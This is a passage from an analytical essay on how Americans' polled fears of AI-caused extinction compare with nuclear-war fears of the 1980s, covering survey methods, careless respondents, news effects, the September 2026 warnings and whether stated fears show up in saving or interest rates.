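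Fiske's evidence is limited here because it concerns ideology more than party, much of it comes from local samples and students, and Americans' party and ideology matched less closely then than they do now. It shows that a president can take a strong position on a catastrophic danger without splitting the public's fears along party lines, but it can't rule out that a president's position split fears about AI that way.

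The best explanation on present evidence is that the news about AI alarmed liberals, and would have alarmed many conservatives too if their own president had not taken the other side. Some of the 61% of liberals may also have been using their answer to criticise Trump or the technology companies. The next Democratic presidency will provide a better test. If liberals then become less alarmed and conservatives more so, while AI carries on much as before, much of the gap depended on who held power.

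### From interviewers to online panels

The move from interviewers and probability samples to opt-in panels affects both who answers and what they say.

A random sample gives people who dislike surveys some chance of being included, at least if they pick up the phone, but an opt-in panel misses them. Weighting can correct for having too few young men, but not for differences between the young men who joined the panel and those who didn't. For its April 2026 survey, YouGov gave some respondents five times the average weight and others about a twentieth of it, so one person could count nearly a hundred times as much as another. It published a margin of error of 3.8 points, which accounts for the weighting but not for the possibility that panel members think differently from other people.

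Interviewers can also affect answers. People may be less willing to admit to an unusual fear when somebody is listening, which could have lowered the nuclear figures, especially among men if Fiske was right. They are also less likely to say they have no opinion, because interviewers often don't offer that choice. In Gallup's April 1982 poll, 7% gave neither answer. When YouGov put "not sure" on the screen in April 2026, 18% chose it. If those people had been pressed to answer and had split like the rest, YouGov's 45% would have been 54%.

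Some AI polls still use the older method. For Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), live interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers in July and reached 963 registered voters. In its September poll on threats to human survival, only 2% gave no opinion. So some of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's figures in the forties may come from people who would have chosen "not sure" on a screen.

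Other pollsters combine the two approaches by recruiting people at random and then surveying them online. Pew Research Center does this, as did the Annenberg Public Policy Center in its survey of 1,320 adults (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). These panels are the nearest modern equivalent to the samples of the 1980s, though people are now much less willing to take part in surveys.

### Careless and bogus answers

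Opt-in panels usually reward members for each survey they finish, so some rush through without reading. Others lie about themselves to qualify for more surveys, and some use software to fill in the answers. Such respondents tend to say yes, partly because a yes to an early question often leads to a longer, better-paid questionnaire. Many also claim to be young. Researchers can catch some of them by asking about something that is true of almost nobody, such as holding a very rare licence, and counting how many say yes.

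False yeses matter most when the true figure is small. Suppose 10% of respondents are careless and 80% of them say yes to any question. They add eight points to the total, so attentive respondents account for only two points of a reported 10%, but 32 points of a reported 40%. The table shows the share of attentive respondents who said yes, under various assumptions about the careless ones.

| Careless share of the sample | Share of them saying yes | True figure when the poll reports 10% | True figure when the poll reports 40% |
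|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 7.9% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 6.3% | 37.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.6% | 38.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 2.2% | 35.6% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 37.5% |

Carelessness could therefore account for half or more of a 10% result, but usually for only a few points of a 40% one. Even in a very bad sample, where 20% of respondents were careless and 80% of those said yes, a reported 40% would mean a true figure of 30%. Politico's finding that 17% thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity is less reliable than YouGov's finding that 46% were concerned. If a tenth of Politico's sample was careless and half of those people picked "almost certain", the true figure was about 13%.

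The second YouGov poll of April 2023 gives a rough idea of how much careless answers could matter. One in ten Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction on the list, which included an alien invasion and a worldwide inability to have children. Some of them may worry about all nine, but people clicking straight down a column would have given the same answers. Excluding this group lowers the figure for AI from 46% to 40%, so careless answers of this kind raised it by at most about six points. Another 17% were not concerned about any of the nine, and some of them may have been careless too, which would have lowered the figure. Excluding both groups gives 49%.

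AIPI deals with the problem by including attention checks and adjusting its weights according to who passes. This helps more with people who don't read the questions than with those who read carefully and lie.

Careless respondents can distort comparisons between groups more than national totals, because some groups contain more of them than others. Suppose 10% of attentive people of every age hold some extreme belief, but 15% of people who say they are young adults are careless, compared with 3% of pensioners. If 80% of the careless say yes, the belief will appear to be held by 20.5% of the young and 12% of the old. The pollster could then report that young people are about 1.7 times as likely to hold it, even though age makes no difference. For a belief that 45% of attentive people share, the false gap would be only about four points.

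YouGov's April 2026 figures on extinction show little sign of careless clicking by young respondents, with 15% of the under-30s and 17% of pensioners very concerned. In the same survey, 12% of the under-30s but hardly any pensioners trusted AI "a great deal" to make ethical decisions. Young people may really be more trusting, but pollsters should suspect careless clicking when a small group, mostly young, gives an extreme answer. The rise in young adults' concern in Pew's surveys is less likely to be distorted in this way, because people can join Pew's panel only by invitation.

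Careless answers can also make unrelated things appear linked. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who said they often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who said they never used them. Frequent users may be more concerned because they have seen more of what AI can do, but some of the gap could also come from people who say yes to everything, and so claim both to use AI often and to fear it. If a quarter of the frequent users had answered that way, concern among the rest would have been 51%, and the gap would have shrunk from 26 points to 14.

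The 19-point rise among liberals is much harder to attribute to careless respondents in the panel. Such respondents were presumably there in 2023 too, so they could explain the rise only if many more had joined by 2026 and nearly all of them had called themselves liberals.

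## How news and films move the numbers

In the autumn of 1983, news about nuclear war seems to have changed how much Americans worried about it, but not how likely they thought it was. Two shocking events and a large publicity campaign came within three months of each other, and pollsters asked some of the same questions before and after. There was a similar burst of alarming news about AI in September 2026, but pollsters had asked few of that month's questions before.

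### Three months in 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 30 October Carl Sagan's article on nuclear winter appeared in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement with 80 million readers. On 20 November ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

Sagan's team promoted its theory carefully, as Powell describes. Sagan wrote about it in Parade before the team's paper had come out in a scientific journal. He also hired a public relations firm and, the day after the article appeared, presented the findings at a conference in Washington with a satellite link to Soviet scientists. In the article, he described a war of 5,000 megatons in which smoke and dust would cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and temperatures would fall to −25°C. He wrote that neither a home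 shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would offer an escape. A box headed "Something you can do" suggested writing to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

*The Day After* caused an argument well before it aired. Conservatives called it propaganda, and antinuclear groups hoped it would bring them recruits. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, issued its first advisory to parents, urging them not to let children watch alone.

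TIME's pollsters asked Americans three times that year how much they worried about nuclear war. These are the shares who worried "a lot", as Powell reports them:

| 1983 | Worried "a lot" | Main events since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| June | 51% | |
| September | 59% | The airliner |
| December | 60% | Nuclear winter and *The Day After* |

Nearly all of the rise came between June and September, before Sagan's article or the film. If TIME's pollsters interviewed about 1,000 people each time, as was usual, an eight-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. The shooting down of the airliner is the most likely cause, although other events that summer may have contributed.

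The share of people who worried a lot rose by only one point between September and December, which could easily be chance. The film and nuclear winter may therefore have had no effect on it. But fear caused by the airliner may have faded during October. If the share had fallen back to 54% by early November and the film had then raised it by six points, TIME would have published the same three figures.

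By the time of the December poll, American missiles had also begun arriving in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators had walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. Even if the December figure had been much higher, the film would have been only one of several possible causes.

### What *The Day After* changed

Researchers knew about the broadcast in advance, so they could plan studies around it. Fiske found scores of these studies, more than on any other subject in the review. They ranged from national samples to a single classroom, and the interviews took place from minutes to months after the film.

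| What researchers measured | What they found after the film |
|---|---|
| Thinking about nuclear war | More of it, fading after several weeks |
| Beliefs about the aftermath | Bleaker |
| Worry and other emotions | Somewhat stronger in some studies, for at least two weeks |
| Perceived likelihood of nuclear war | No measurable change |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |

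Viewers became more pessimistic specifically about what the film had shown: whether there would be enough shelters, food and medical care; how many people would survive; whether they themselves would survive; and whether the country could rebuild. The film gave them much less reason to revise their views on whether a war would start.

Fiske reports no increase in people's estimates of the chance of nuclear war after the film. This is surprising because psychologists have found that imagining an event can make it seem more probable, and about 100 million people had just watched a realistic nuclear attack. If vivid images alone could raise these estimates, this film should have done so.

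However, in one set of studies, non-viewers as well as viewers thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast, felt more hopeless about it and had less desire to survive one. Another study concluded that the coverage surrounding the film, more than the film itself, had made people think about nuclear war. Comparing viewers with non-viewers only after the broadcast would therefore have missed most of the effect, so researchers had to question people beforehand as well.

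The audience was also self-selected and may already have expected the film to be upsetting. One experiment suggested that this expectation made the film's emotional impact stronger, so some of the distress that viewers reported may have come from weeks of being told the film would upset them.

A 1970 study found similar effects among audiences of the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*. The film made viewers more anxious and less willing to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their views on nuclear policy. The two studies, more than a decade apart, agreed on this point, so the lack of a policy effect in 1983 was probably not a fluke.

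Fiske explains the pattern through salience. Thinking more about an issue tends to strengthen whatever people already thought or felt about it. Most Americans already had a bleak idea of nuclear war, so it became bleaker. Most also already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, which left little room for support to rise. But a lack of room can't explain why the perceived likelihood of war stayed the same, since less than half the public called a war likely.

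### Expectations of war in the national polls

National polls also show no large rise in expectations of war. Powell's yearly average for questions about the likelihood of nuclear war was 40% in 1982 and 39% in 1983.

A one-point difference is weak evidence for Powell's view that expectations were already falling. The 44 questions from 1980 to 1991 average fewer than four a year, and they covered different periods. Replacing one with a question about a longer period could move a yearly average by several points. Powell also gives inconsistent dates for one Roper poll, which makes it harder to place in the sequence of events. The averages are still evidence against a large and lasting rise in 1983.

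A yearly polling average would barely show a short-lived effect. Suppose *The Day After* had raised expectations of nuclear war by ten points for the last six weeks of 1983. If pollsters had spread their questions evenly over the year, the yearly average would have risen by only about one point. The studies in Fiske's review are better evidence of short-term effects because many of them surveyed people within days or weeks of the broadcast.

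The TIME and Powell figures suggest that worry and perceived likelihood responded differently to the news. The share who worried a lot rose by nine points over six months, while the share who expected a war stayed about the same from one year to the next. The comparison is rough because TIME repeated one question, while Powell's figures come from a mixture of questions. But people can become more worried without changing their estimate of the risk. For example, someone who has always put the chance of war at one in five may hardly think about it until an airliner is shot down.

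### The crises nobody heard about

The public knew nothing about what may have been the most dangerous moments of that autumn. In the early hours of 26 September, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warning.

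In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. Historians still disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war.

The American public learned about both episodes only years later, so neither could have affected the polls in 1983. If Petrov had decided differently, the danger might have risen greatly within minutes, but a poll taken that morning would have looked the same as one from the day before.

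Polls therefore show how people responded to the dangers they heard about, but they are a poor guide to how large the danger was at the time. The downing of the airliner probably raised worry because everyone knew about it, but that doesn't mean the risk of war rose more on 1 September than on 26 September. Polls on AI have the same limit, because people can react only to accidents and warnings that somebody makes public.

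### The extinction question since 2023

The closest AI equivalent to TIME's repeated question is YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. The table also includes YouGov's question on whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. The late 2024 figure for extinction comes from a report on the survey in MarketingProfs, a marketing trade publication, and most of the 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025).

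| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI's effects on society to be negative |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (both polls) | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| Late 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

The 2023 extinction statement had no visible lasting effect on concern. It came out between the first two polls in the table, and concern was three points lower in November than in April. Concern may have jumped in June and fallen back by the autumn, but a poll in November couldn't show that.

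Concern then fell to 36% by late 2024, ten points below its starting level. Polls of this size each have a margin of error of about four points, so a difference between two of them is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least five or six points. The fall was well above that threshold, the six-point rise between March and June 2025 barely reached it, and the two-point rise after that was below it.

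From late 2024, answers to the two questions moved in much the same way. Concern about extinction rose by seven points between late 2024 and June 2025, and the share expecting negative effects on society rose by 13 points. Both then changed little until April 2026. Over the three months to June 2025, YouGov also found more people very concerned about misleading deepfakes (up from 58% to 63%) and about human dependence on technology (up from 45% to 50%). The share with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% to 50%.

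This looks more like a growing dislike of AI in general than a response to warnings about extinction. People who have come to dislike AI because it makes mistakes or fills their screens with fake videos may also say they are more concerned that it will end the human race, partly to express that dislike. Warnings about extinction could also have made people more negative about AI in general, but then the extinction figure would probably have risen more than the other figure, and it rose less.

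Opinion of AI did not worsen on every subject. In June 2025, about 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI, almost the same as in 2023 and 2024. The share who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%. So people's fears for their own jobs probably did not cause the rise in concern about extinction.

Other repeated polls differ slightly on when opinion soured. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less positive in 2026 after improving for two years, and shifted most among young adults. The earlier improvement is consistent with the fall in concern about extinction up to late 2024, but that concern was already rising again by mid-2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found little recent change on a broader question. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life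 was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

A national total can also stay stable while opinion within groups changes a lot. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over were concerned about AI ending humanity. Three years later, the two groups were almost level. If these figures are accurate, young people became much less worried and older people much more worried, while the national figure fell by one point.

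### Experiments with warnings

An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning by randomly assigning people different messages on the same day and comparing their answers. A trend can't, because other things happen between polls. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three such experiments, conducted online with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate harms to society or about its benefits.

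The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks. Concern about immediate harms such as bias did not fall, although some critics of extinction warnings had feared it would. Participants were still much more concerned about these harms than about extinction.

The experiments show that warnings can change people's answers immediately, but they don't show how long the effect lasts. Someone who has just read that AI may destroy humanity still has the idea in mind when answering the next question. People thought more about nuclear war after watching *The Day After*, but this faded within several weeks, and reading a few headlines is a much weaker experience than a two-hour film and the national debate about it. But warnings outside experiments can continue for months, and people hear them from friends and politicians as well as the news.

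Participants also had to read the headlines, while in ordinary life many people would never have seen them. If a warning raised concern by ten points among people who noticed it, and a quarter of the public noticed it, the national figure would rise by only two and a half points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A warning can therefore have a real effect in an experiment without visibly changing a trend such as YouGov's.

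Polls taken after the pause letter of 2023 offer some evidence of how quickly an effect can fade. In the first days of April, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development when asked a question that quoted the letter's warning. About a week later, YouGov asked a third of its second sample the same question in the same words, and support was 61%. The smaller sample has a margin of error of more than five points, but an eight-point difference is still unlikely to be chance.

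The letter may have had less influence as it left the news. The two questionnaires also differed, but the change in order should, if anything, have raised support in the second poll, because people had just answered questions about nine ways humanity could end. Including the warning in the question made little difference in the second poll. Perhaps most people whom the letter would sway had already heard about it, or perhaps few people are swayed by a single sentence in a questionnaire.

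### September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, but considered current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety described both in its newsletter that month, as public attention to the dangers of AI surged.

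Pollsters responded quickly:

- **10 September:** British adults answered a question about whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, in YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026). A longer article, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, linked British opinion to that week's series of warnings.
- **13–15 September:** Public First interviewed Americans for Politico. The Express Tribune reported the results on 16 September, "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", and Common Dreams put the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in its headline the same day.
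- **18 September:** A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. It also found that most wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it.
- **18–21 September:** The Economist and YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, and reported that concerns were "rising quickly". Among independents, 45% called the risks very serious, which was closer to the Democrats' 53% than to the Republicans' 29%.
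- **30 September:** Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Comparing the 63% from the middle of September with the 73% from the end doesn't show whether the country grew more frightened during the month, because the pollsters asked about different things. Quinnipiac's question about a possible threat would probably have produced a higher figure than Politico's on any day.

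The same problem affects comparisons with earlier months. Landymore's headline on the Politico poll said that most Americans were "now" terrified of AI, and the article treated the result as a sign that people believed the warnings from AI's leaders. But in October 2025, nearly a year before those warnings, Android Central described a survey in which 53% said that AI would probably destroy humanity. In June 2026, Jain reported that only 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely. The Politico result looks like a modest increase over the first poll and a huge one over the second, but neither comparison is sound.

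Repeated questions give a better idea of what changed. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and the earlier results appear in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026):

| | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Views on this question became much more negative in the year before March 2026 and then stopped changing. The September warnings apparently had no effect. That fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about catastrophe affected concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about ordinary harms. The warnings were about extinction, and a person could believe them without expecting AI to become more harmful in daily life soon.

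The repeated question about AI ending humanity did show a change, at least among some Americans. In September YouGov reported that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Its previous poll on the question, in April, had put the whole country at 45%. The national figure for September can be estimated from the two groups. If liberals make up about 30% of adults, conservatives 35% and everybody else 35%, the result depends on the last group:

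| Concerned, among everybody else | Implied national figure |
|---|---|
| 38% | 47% |
| 45% | 49% |
| 50% | 51% |

Concern was therefore probably around half, a few points higher than in April and well above its low of 36% in late 2024. It may have been only slightly higher than the 46% of April 2023. The rise looks steep when measured from 2024, but the 2023 figure suggests that much of it was a recovery from an earlier fall.

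The September warnings may not have caused the whole increase since April. In the five months between the two polls, the growing political divide over AI could have raised concern among liberals without new information about the danger. A poll in late August would have helped to separate these explanations.

Pollsters tend to ask about a danger only once it is in the news, so they rarely have a poll from before. Fiske describes the same habit in the nuclear era, when surveys became more common after the first Soviet atomic test, the creation of the hydrogen bomb and the Cuban missile crisis. As a result, there are many polls from frightening months and few from quiet ones, and averaging all the available polls from a year will probably overstate how worried people were for most of that year.

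The 1983 findings may also be a poor guide to how the September warnings affected people's estimates of the likelihood of extinction. *The Day After* showed the consequences of a war but gave no estimate of its probability. Hubinger's warning was an estimate from someone inside a leading AI company, and listeners who trusted Hubinger had good reason to revise their own. To find out whether people did, a pollster would have to repeat a likelihood question such as the one Jain described in June with the same kind of sample.

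### Whether the alarm lasted

The studies of *The Day After* suggest that much of the extra attention from a single event disappears within several weeks. In the TIME polls, however, the share who worried a lot was as high in December 1983 as in September, though there was enough new alarming news in those three months that it could have kept worry up. These studies and polls therefore give no simple rule for when a rise in concern about AI should fade.

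Polls from later in 2026 are only a partial test. In a poll that Fortune reported in October, 64% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Unease was still widespread, but a person can want AI to slow down because of jobs or electricity prices, without fearing extinction.

A better comparison would use the question about AI's effects on society, which YouGov asked again on 5 November in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). In April, YouGov had found that 46% expected negative effects and 31% positive ones. Comparing the two results requires some care because the November question was a stand-alone daily question, while the April one came near the start of a long survey about AI, just after people had picked words to describe their feelings about it.

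Even a clear change on that question would not show whether fear of extinction had changed too. The two moved together between 2024 and early 2026, but they could have diverged in September, when the warnings were specifically about extinction and responses to Quinnipiac's question about everyday harm stayed flat. The most useful evidence would come from asking the extinction question again, with the same wording, in a month when AI is not dominating the news. If around half of respondents are still concerned then, the rise was more than a reaction to a few weeks of headlines.

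## Whether people act on their answers

Someone who tells a pollster that a catastrophe is likely may believe it, or may be giving an expressive answer, which conveys fear of a technology or anger at the people in charge without committing them to anything. Both answers count the same in a poll. People's later behaviour should distinguish the two, because beliefs about the future normally affect plans.

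If people who give high answers believe them, they should act differently when the danger affects a decision. They should save less for old age and care more about which politicians would reduce the risk, and a few should join a campaign. If the answers are expressive, these people may also agree with other alarming statements, but they should save and vote much like their neighbours. Changed behaviour is fairly good evidence of belief, but unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence against it, because people may believe in the danger and see nothing useful to do about it.

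### Letters, petitions and shelters

The evidence from the 1980s seems to favour the expressive reading. "Most people do nothing," Fiske concluded, apart from telling pollsters that they supported a nuclear freeze. They did not write to newspapers or politicians, sign petitions, or join antinuclear groups. Yet by Fiske's reckoning they put their chance of dying in a nuclear attack at about one in three. Even *The Day After* brought no flood of letters or calls to the White House, Congress or the television networks, though some people rang a toll-free antinuclear number, mainly for information.

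People can fully believe in a danger and still do little about it. Fiske begins the review with a friend who has cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend understands and believes the diagnosis and wants effective treatment, but seldom thinks about the odds, joins no organisations and carries on with ordinary life.

The few people who campaigned against nuclear weapons held opinions only somewhat stronger than everybody else's. They differed mainly in how much they thought about nuclear war, typically several minutes a day, and in their confidence that citizens working together could make it less likely. Survivalists did not share this faith in politics and instead prepared to survive a war.

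People who rated nuclear war as both very likely and very severe were also more inclined to say they would get involved. This supports reading the answers as real beliefs, though a stated intention to get involved is itself only a survey answer.

Everyone else may have had a good reason not to act. Suppose one letter to the president lowered the chance of a nuclear war by one in a billion, and the war would certainly kill the writer. A person who would pay $10,000 to eliminate a one-in-a-thousand risk of death should, at the same rate, value the letter at one cent. A stamp cost 20 cents in 1983, so under these assumptions it was rational not to write, even for someone who thought war was likely.

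If the war would also kill the other 230 million or so Americans, and the writer values each of those lives as highly as their own, the letter is worth about $2.3 million. The excuse that one person can change nothing therefore works only for people who care mainly about themselves or who think a letter has practically no effect. Fiske found no evidence that most people expected their actions to have consequences. Most people also do little about any political issue beyond voting, so their inaction on nuclear war doesn't show that their answers about it were less sincere than their answers on other issues.

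### What people put first

In December 1983, 60% of Americans said they worried a lot about nuclear war, but only 18% named something related to it as the country's most important problem, while 52% named the economy. The futility of writing letters can't explain why so few people put nuclear war first, because telling a pollster that an issue matters most takes no effort. Unemployment was above 8%, and many Americans must have known somebody who was out of work. Powell concludes that immediate and tangible concerns like these shaped how Americans responded to apocalyptic fears.

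Some people may also have deliberately avoided thinking about nuclear war. In 1981, 47% told Newsweek that they tried to put it out of their minds. If that was true, fear was the reason they thought about nuclear war so little. But the answer was also a flattering way to explain doing nothing, and people who had never thought much about the subject could have picked it too.

The most-important-problem question is usually open, so people answer in their own words, whereas a closed question gives them a list. In 1986 the survey researchers Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick showed that the ranking of nuclear war depends on which form the pollster uses. Someone who is trying not to think about nuclear war is unlikely to mention it unprompted but may well choose it from a list. A low ranking on an open question is therefore good evidence of low salience but much weaker evidence that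 people don't believe in the danger.

The poll of June 2026 that Jain describes allows a closer look, because it asked the same voters about extinction and about their priorities. A quarter of them thought extinction from AI likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. The other combinations follow by subtraction from the totals:

| Share of all registered voters | AI a top-two issue | AI not a top-two issue | Total |
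|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding or chance could explain the difference. About two-thirds of the voters who made AI a priority had not called extinction likely, and presumably chose it because they cared about jobs, children or electricity bills.

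This is evidence against the belief reading. People who expected AI to kill everybody should have been much more likely than other voters to rank it highly. Some may have thought that extinction was generations away or that neither party would do anything about it, and some may have used their two choices on other concerns, such as rising prices. But these reasons probably would not cancel out almost all the effect of a firm belief. Most of the 27% probably held a weak belief or were expressing unease.

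Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care", since people can care about an issue they rank third or fourth. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. The poll offers some support for this, as voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain also points out that polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans in 2022. If AI caused a visible disaster, its rank among voters' priorities could change just as fast.

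### Saving for a future that may not come

Saving is a better test than activism, because people can cut their own saving without persuading anyone else to act. Money put away for retirement is useless to someone who dies first, so a person who expects a war has less reason to save. The economist Joel Slemrod argued that fear of nuclear war should reduce saving.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. A worker earns everything in the first half of adult life and lives off savings, which earn no interest, in the second. Let *q* be the chance of surviving to retire and *s* the share of earnings saved. If a given percentage rise in spending is worth the same at any level of spending, the best choice of *s* maximises ln(1 − *s*) + *q* ln(*s*), which gives *s* = *q*/(1 + *q*).

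| Chance that a catastrophe kills the worker before retirement | Best share of earnings to save |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 2% | 49.5% |
| One-third | 40% |
| One-half | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

Someone who fully believed Fiske's one-in-three chance of war would still save four-fifths as much as someone who expected no war. A good survey could detect that difference, even though friends might never notice it.

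Researchers tested whether people save less when they expect war. Slemrod compared nineteen wealthy countries in 1981–84, holding other influences on saving constant. For each additional 10% of the population that thought a world war likely, the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (Russett, 1994) followed the United States over time, using old polls and a measure of expert opinion from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It found that expectations of war had a significant negative effect on saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

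The comparison of countries gives an implausibly large effect. The share of Americans who put the chance of a world war at 50% or higher fell by 20 points between 1986 and 1989. If fear of war had reduced saving by as much as the comparison suggests, private saving should have risen by about eight percentage points, but American households' saving rate barely changed. According to a grant summary on the research database Grantome, Americans had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest personal saving rates in the industrialised world. But they also differed from Germans or Japanese in their access to credit, their pensions and their tax system, and with only nineteen countries it is hard to separate these influences.

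Bruce Russett and Slemrod therefore studied individuals, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990, with 431 respondents in the analysis. They compared people's fear of nuclear war with three measures of saving: whether they were adding to their savings or running them down, how their actual saving had changed, and how much they planned to save relative to their current saving. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that people who thought nuclear war more likely scored lower on all three measures. The relationship was statistically significant and remained after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

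This is the best evidence from the nuclear era that some people's answers corresponded to their behavior, but the small sample makes the size of the effect uncertain. If half of the 431 people had been fearful and half had not, the share of savers in the two groups would have had to differ by about nine percentage points to be statistically significant. Studies that barely reach such a high threshold tend to overestimate the effect, because they would have found no significant difference if chance had pushed the result the other way.

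Low savings could also cause fear of war. A person with nothing in the bank might find it comforting to think that the future is doubtful anyway. Or a gloomy outlook could cause both, since a pessimist may expect war, expect to lose their job, and see no point in planning. Fiske had faced the same difficulty with the link between personal problems and nuclear anxiety. The psychological controls in the 1990 study should have removed some of this influence, but a few telephone questions can't fully measure temperament. Interviewing the same people for several years would have helped, because a lifelong pessimist's outlook stays much the same while the danger of war rises and falls.

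### From nuclear fear to interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applied the same reasoning to AI. People who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save, and people who expect it to make them very rich have little reason to, because their savings will matter little to them later. In both cases people lend less and want to borrow more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. High long-term rates would then be a sign that investors expect one of these outcomes.

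An earlier online essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish sets out the formula, known as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate, and *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mixture of lean and rich years. *ρ* is how much people discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't be alive to see it. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would lift the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022 the actual rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. They inferred that either investors expected neither explosive growth nor a high risk of extinction within the next few decades, or the market was badly wrong.

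A yearly risk of extinction adds roughly its own size to *ρ*. A 50% chance within ten years is about 6.7% a year and should raise interest rates by about seven percentage points, an obvious increase. But the median college graduate surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 2% chance of extinction by AI by 2100, which would add less than 0.03 points, far too little to detect among everything else that moves the bond market. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect extinction soon, but they are compatible with a risk large enough to justify a great deal of government spending.

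Investors' views also don't represent the public's well. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly an average of investors' views weighted by wealth, so a frightened person with no savings has no influence on prices. One reader of the essay doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. Others replied that professionals with so much money at stake were unlikely to ignore it.

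The nuclear studies play only a small part in the argument. Chow and colleagues call them "tentative", and their paper reverses the result, saying that people who feared nuclear war saved more. The earlier essay reports the result correctly but notes "severe limitations" in the evidence. One is that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and people who expect to survive a disaster may save more to have something to fall back on. Fear of war could therefore raise or lower saving. People who feared war saved less in 1990, which suggests that they were thinking more of their own deaths than of hardship afterwards. This fits with the 70% of Americans who rated their chances of survival as poor.

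Chow and colleagues put more weight on studies of individual health. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings show that people change long-term plans when they believe they will die young. They are weaker evidence about polls, because a genetic test gives people a much firmer basis for belief than a general impression of AI.

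More recent work has weakened the case for a link between expectations of AI and interest rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined American government bonds around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and were still lower 15 trading days later, whereas they should have risen if each release had made investors more afraid of extinction. In a simple model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought an extreme outcome less likely, or both. The extreme outcome could be extinction or limitless wealth, which have the same effect on prices because both make bonds worthless to their owners.

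People who expect transformative AI might even save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households competing for shares of the future AI workforce, which go to those who are already wealthy. The households save aggressively, even though everyone would be better off if they all saved less. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safest interest rate falls to near zero. Both models concern economic transformation, not extinction. But a person who thinks transformation and extinction are both possible could have reasons to save more and reasons to save less, and a survey might find no change in saving.

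### People who expect an AI catastrophe

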